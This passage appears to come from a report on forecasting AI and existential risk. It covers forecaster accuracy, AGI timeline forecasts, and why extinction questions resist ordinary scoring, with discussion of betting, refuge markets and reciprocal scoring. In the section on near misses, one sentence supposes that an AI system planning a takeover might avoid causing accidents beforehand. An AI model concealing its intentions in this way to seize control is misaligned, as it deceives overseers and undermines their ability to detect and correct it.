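Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of existential risk, and found correlations close to zero, so the results give no reason to prefer the low estimates or the high ones. They also don't show that short-range skill is useless, because 38 questions are too few to separate forecasters reliably and the participants' scores were close together.

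Sempere gives several reasons to expect forecasting skill to carry over poorly to long-term questions. Forecasters improve by making predictions and seeing the results, which they can rarely do when questions take decades to resolve. They may also learn habits that work only for short-term questions, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than people think.

A forecaster who predicts no change can build an excellent record before a disaster. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, and none happens for 49 years. Someone who said 2% every year would have a total log score of -0.99, worse than the -0.05 of someone who said 0.1%. If the catastrophe came in the fiftieth year, the totals would be -4.90 and -6.96, and the person who said 2% would be ahead. Similarly, individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change,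 partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen.

There is little direct evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Sempere quotes Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, who wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. Sempere also cites a more encouraging 2023 study, in which experts' forecasts of slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. But questions about slow-moving variables tend to be easy, and AI has changed quickly.

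More recent forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress, as those in the tournament did. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

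### Forecasts since 2022

Samotsvety made new AGI forecasts in January 2023, when Epoch AI asked for them for a literature review. Eight members took part. They defined AGI as an AI that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. In an adversarial test, the judges try hard to expose the AI. Samotsvety (2023) reported average chances of AGI of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. On average, the forecasters thought AGI would be more likely than not by 2041. Epoch AI's team rated this the best of the judgement-based forecasts it reviewed.

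The forecasters agreed more closely about timing than they had about risk. Their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%, so the choice of average hardly mattered, and the geometric mean of odds gave 30%. They had become somewhat more confident that AGI would come soon since September, when they put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32%, though they defined AGI differently then. They attributed the change partly to having spent more time thinking about the question and using the latest AI systems.

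Lifland has since published his main AI forecasts with other colleagues. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, is a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. He and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026. Lifland has therefore overestimated AI progress in some forecasts and underestimated it in others.

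By November 2026 he and his co-authors had moved closer to the original scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. If they are right, Samotsvety's 31% forecast for AGI by 2030 will look far better than the superforecasters' 1%, but its 25% forecast for a takeover by 2100 will still be unresolved.

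## Why questions about extinction cannot be scored in the usual way

Ordinary scoring works because forecasters can expect a score whatever happens. If one possible outcome would prevent them from being scored, the log score no longer rewards honesty. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and pays for the answer after the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm would pay nothing, so the forecaster does best to answer zero, whatever the true risk.

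### When a score would never arrive

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to record a Yes or receive a score. Much the same is true of lbiii's question about AI cutting the population below 5,000, since so few survivors would probably not keep a forecasting website running.

A global catastrophe, as the Ragnarök series defines it, could leave more than seven billion survivors. Metaculus might keep operating, or it might lose its staff, servers or funding. It would be much less likely to keep operating after a near-extinction.

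Conditional questions can also go unscored because their condition never occurs. Tamay Besiroglu's question about whether AI will be the cause of any global catastrophe closes on 1 January 2100. If there has been no catastrophe by then, Metaculus would usually annul the question, and the community puts the chance of that at 65%. His question about whether an AI catastrophe would lead to near-extinction has about a 91% chance of annulment, because an AI catastrophe has to happen first. Metaculus has scheduled that question to resolve in June 2101, but a near-extinction can take up to 25 years under the series' definition, so a catastrophe in the 2090s might still be unfolding.

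The chance that a question will be annulled doesn't by itself give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. Lehmann explains that a proper scoring rule stays proper when every score has the same chance of counting. If that chance is 9% whichever answer is right, all expected scores shrink to 9% of their size, and the honest forecast still has the best expected score. But Metaculus would score these two Ragnarök questions only after a global catastrophe, when the site might no longer exist.

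### How much the best forecast changes

Suppose a forecaster believes that a catastrophe has probability $p$ and reports $q$. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster's log score is $\ln(1-q)$. If it does, there is a chance $s$ that the score of $\ln q$ still reaches the forecaster and matters to them. The expected score is

$$ps \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

Its slope, $ps/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero at

$$q = \frac{ps}{ps + 1 - p}$$

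This is the same as multiplying the forecaster's true odds by $s$. The best reports for three different beliefs are:

| Chance that the score still matters after a catastrophe ($s$) | Belief of 1% | Belief of 10% | Belief of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The formula gives zero in the last row, but Metaculus doesn't accept forecasts below 0.1%, so a forecaster in that row would enter 0.1% whether they thought the chance of extinction was 1% or 50%. Readers can't correct for this, because they don't know what value of $s$ each forecaster is using. A forecast of 1% could come from a belief of 1%, 2% if $s$ is 0.5, or about 9% if $s$ is 0.1.

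The question about near-extinction after an AI catastrophe could go unscored whichever answer is right, so the distortion depends on how likely a score is under each answer. Suppose a forecaster's true forecast is 30%, and they have a 50% chance of receiving a score after a lesser catastrophe but only a 10% chance after a near-extinction. They would maximize their expected score by reporting about 8%. The question about AI as the cause is less distorted, unless Metaculus is less likely to survive an AI catastrophe than a war or a pandemic.

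### Do forecasters care about points in 2100?

A Metaculus user once joked that the best strategy on the extinction question was to enter the lowest possible probability. Some active users worried that others took the idea seriously. A sceptic replied that the idea depends on people caring about points they will receive in 2100. The sceptic put the chance that Metaculus still exists then at 6%, the chance that a given user is still alive at 1%, and the chance that such a user still cares at 15%, for a combined chance of roughly one in 10,000.

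At those odds, forecasters gain almost nothing by understating the risk. Someone who believes the risk is 10% but enters 0.1% raises their expected Baseline score by about 14 points if they are certain to care about the score whenever humanity survives. If the chance that they will care is one in 10,000, the gain is about a thousandth of a point, and even a slight preference for honesty would outweigh it. The community prediction for extinction is 1%, ten times the minimum, so most forecasters don't seem to be following the advice in the joke.

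But a careful forecast brings almost no reward either, which is probably the larger problem. Lehmann points out that people who care only about the reward won't do research that takes any effort if it brings them none. Forecasters who have done the research still can't find out whether they were wrong.

Forecasters are more tempted to understate the risk when the deadline is close. If AGI arrived on the community's median date, the question about extinction within the following five years would resolve in 2038, when many of today's users may still care about their scores.

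There is some evidence that good forecasters think this way. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a question on CSET-Foretell about whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. A forecaster in the site's top 1% commented that a Yes would bring a lot of points, while a No would probably take five years, by which time he wouldn't care. By the same reasoning as above, someone who believed in a 30% chance of a lawsuit and cared a fifth as much about the score after a No should have reported 68%.

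Metaculus encourages users to state their true beliefs on questions where extinction biases the incentives. This may help a little. According to Lehmann, several experiments found that people answered more accurately when researchers told them that honesty would maximise their reward, without explaining how. But Metaculus can't truthfully say this about extinction questions, and an honest forecaster may still do no research.

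### Why betting markets don't solve the problem

Money doesn't remove the distortion, because winnings are useless to the dead. Suppose a contract pays \$1 if some event $E$ happens. A buyer who cares only about outcomes in which humanity survives until the contract pays out should value it at

$$P(E \mid \text{survival}) = P(E) \times \frac{P(\text{survival} \mid E)}{P(\text{survival})}$$

A contract on extinction is therefore worth nothing, and contracts on related events are mispriced. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before a contract pays out, and the chance of extinction by then is 20% if it arrives and zero if it doesn't. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving, including a 40% chance of surviving with AGI. A contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives is worth 40/90 of a dollar, or about 44 cents, although the true chance of arrival is 50%. Contracts on events that make extinction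 less likely, such as an effective treaty on AI, are overpriced instead.

The bias is small when extinction before the payout is unlikely. If the total risk is 1%, a contract on an event that would rule out extinction is overpriced by only about 1%, or half a cent on a 50-cent contract.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks markets have a more basic problem, even though people might survive many such disasters and still collect on their bets. In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, he notes that bettors who overestimate the risk keep losing money, while those who underestimate it lose only if the catastrophe comes. Even a correct bet on catastrophe can look foolish for a long time. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, paying one cent a year for a contract with an expected value of two cents is a good bet, yet the buyer has about a two-in-three chance of losing every year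 for 20 years.

### Tickets to a refuge

The economist Robin Hanson proposed betting on something that becomes valuable before a disaster. In *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a refuge with years of food and power and about 80 residents. Thirty of the places go to members of the public who hold tickets for a particular period. If a disaster in that period seems more likely, the ticket price should rise, and ticket holders can sell at a profit while money is still useful.

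The price would also depend on interest rates and on how rich people are. Hanson's later version, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, therefore pairs each refuge with an equally basic resort that offers little protection. The number of resort tickets it takes to buy one refuge ticket indicates the risk. He also suggested tickets valid only if a government adopts a certain policy, such as a geoengineering programme. If refuge tickets cost fewer resort tickets with the policy than without it, traders expect the policy to reduce the risk.

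The indicator would still be hard to turn into a probability, because the price also depends on how much buyers would pay to survive. Suppose a resort ticket costs \$500 and buyers value a place in the refuge during a disaster at \$1 million. A 0.1% chance of disaster then adds \$1,000 to the price of a refuge ticket, making it worth three resort tickets. If buyers value the place at \$10 million, a 0.01% chance adds the same amount.

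A reader objected that people in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson replied that prices would still be informative if refuges had a substantial chance of honouring the tickets, and would mislead policymakers only if that chance depended heavily on the policy in question. Joshua Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, adds that tickets are relevant only to disasters in which shelters help and people have time to reach them. This is a serious weakness for AI risk, because ticket prices would leave out some of the worst scenarios. A refuge might protect people from a pandemic that someone engineered with AI, but probably not from a hostile AI that controlled the world outside.

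### Near misses and smaller disasters

Armstrong suggested a market in near misses, such as conventional wars between nuclear powers or accidents in biotechnology laboratories. People survive these events, and they happen repeatedly, so both optimists and pessimists would lose money when they were wrong. Metaculus's questions about AI malfunctions before 2032 and Samotsvety's 2024 forecasts of disasters that kill a million people apply a similar idea to AI.

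Smaller disasters are hard to interpret as evidence about larger ones. Frequent AI accidents might mean that a catastrophe is coming, or they might lead governments to impose rules that prevent it. An AI system planning a takeover might also avoid causing accidents beforehand.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether near-term questions could settle the dispute over AI risk. It brought together people sceptical of the risk and people concerned about it, who each spent 25 to 100 hours on the project. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the typical pair of opponents differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. One of the best questions resolving by 2030 was expected to close the gap by only about 1.2 points. Near-term questions can show who forecasts near-term AI developments well, but most of the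 disagreement about 2100 would remain.

Choice-matching is meant to reward honesty about long-term questions by using near-term ones. It groups people by their answers to the long-term question and pays each person partly according to how well others in the group do on the near-term question. Someone who expects AI progress to be slow would want to be grouped with others who expect the same. This works only if people think answers to the two questions are related. Lehmann describes a study in Warsaw that paired support for new solar panels with donations to reforestation. Only 54% of survey participants thought that people who favoured one would also favour the other more, and up to 25% thought they would favour it less.

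### Forecasts of later forecasts

A site could also ask forecasters what probability people will give in five years. Fox suggests betting on how people will bet when they are closer to the event, assuming they will know more by then. A forecaster who trusts the later estimate and expects it to average 20% should give 20% now. The site could link several such questions, each about the forecast five years later, so that forecasters receive regular scores on a question about 2100.

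The weakness is that every score depends on another forecast rather than on the event. If the later forecasters understate the risk, people who predict them accurately will understate it too. Changes in the crowd can also affect scores more than changes in the evidence. The steep fall in Metaculus's median for near-extinction after an AI catastrophe may be an example. Someone who foresaw it would have scored very well, even if they knew nothing about AI.

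### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. An organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into separate teams and pays each person based on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to research the question carefully, they should predict that its median will match their own best estimate of the truth.

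Forecasters could also agree without doing any work. Suppose three people must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, or they could all say zero. Karger and colleagues showed that the researched answer is the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the research, and everyone believes that all careful researchers will reach the same answer. That belief is hard to justify for AI risk, since Samotsvety's forecasters still disagreed widely after weeks of discussing the same report.

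The team tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions whose answers would be known by the end of the month. The questions covered subjects including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers randomly assigned participants from the survey site Prolific to three groups, and 1,284 remained after exclusions. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the prizes went to people drawn at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

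| Group | People | Median error, central estimates | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | -0.34 | -0.32 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | 423 | -0.53 | -0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | -0.52 | -0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | -0.87 | -0.82 |

The errors are in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts pulled up its average. On central estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as rewarding accuracy directly. On the full range, which included participants' high and low estimates, it did slightly worse but still beat the control group.

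Lehmann points out that this wasn't quite a test of the method. Participants predicted a panel of superforecasters, whom they may have trusted to be nearly right, rather than another group like themselves. The superforecasters were also competing for accuracy prizes. On an extinction question, the panel would have no such incentive to give honest forecasts.

For their second study, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters in the summer of 2020. Over two weeks, the teams estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change the totals. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They expected the combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to have the largest effect, preventing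 more than 40,000 deaths in 2020.

Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low:

| Year | Median forecast | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,212 | 317,000 by 29 September |

These errors show that skilled forecasters can agree closely and still be far from the truth. The teams may still have been right about which policies would work best, and their 2020 forecast was similar to other projections at the time.

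Agreement is good evidence only when people reach it independently. Two teams that read the same reports and share the same assumptions can make the same mistake, and reciprocal scoring then rewards them for it. It can also penalise a better-informed forecaster, because someone who believes the risk is 10% but expects the other team to say 2% will score better by saying 2%. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the average difference was small.

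Private information creates a similar problem. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams will usually find whatever one member knows. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But confidential results from an AI company might be impossible for outsiders to find, and an employee who knew them would score better by ignoring them.

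Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster's best answer also depends on which group they have to predict. In 2022, a forecaster rewarded for matching Samotsvety should have given a far higher AI risk than one rewarded for matching superforecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, but this method could not show which group was closer to the truth.

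Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) make a more modest case for the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They propose using it alongside ordinary scoring, including to judge which explanations are insightful and which policies would reduce the risk most. They argue that even if it improved judgements only over the next one to five years, the expected number of lives saved would be enormous.

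### Newer evidence on scoring without an answer

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods in 2025 and concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend using them yet. Many are so complicated that participants can't tell how their answers affect their pay. In one experiment with a simple method, participants soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more than true ones, while a group that received a flat fee was more honest.

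Two studies from 2025 are more encouraging. Atanasov and colleagues tested forecasts of unlikely events and found that scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against the outcome. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked participants to work out which of two boxes was the correct one, and let them get clues by doing extra unpaid tasks. People whose pay depended on other participants' choices did more of these tasks than people on a flat fee, but fewer than people betting on the actual answer. Rewards based on other people's answers can therefore encourage some research, which extinction questions on Metaculus currently do very little to reward.
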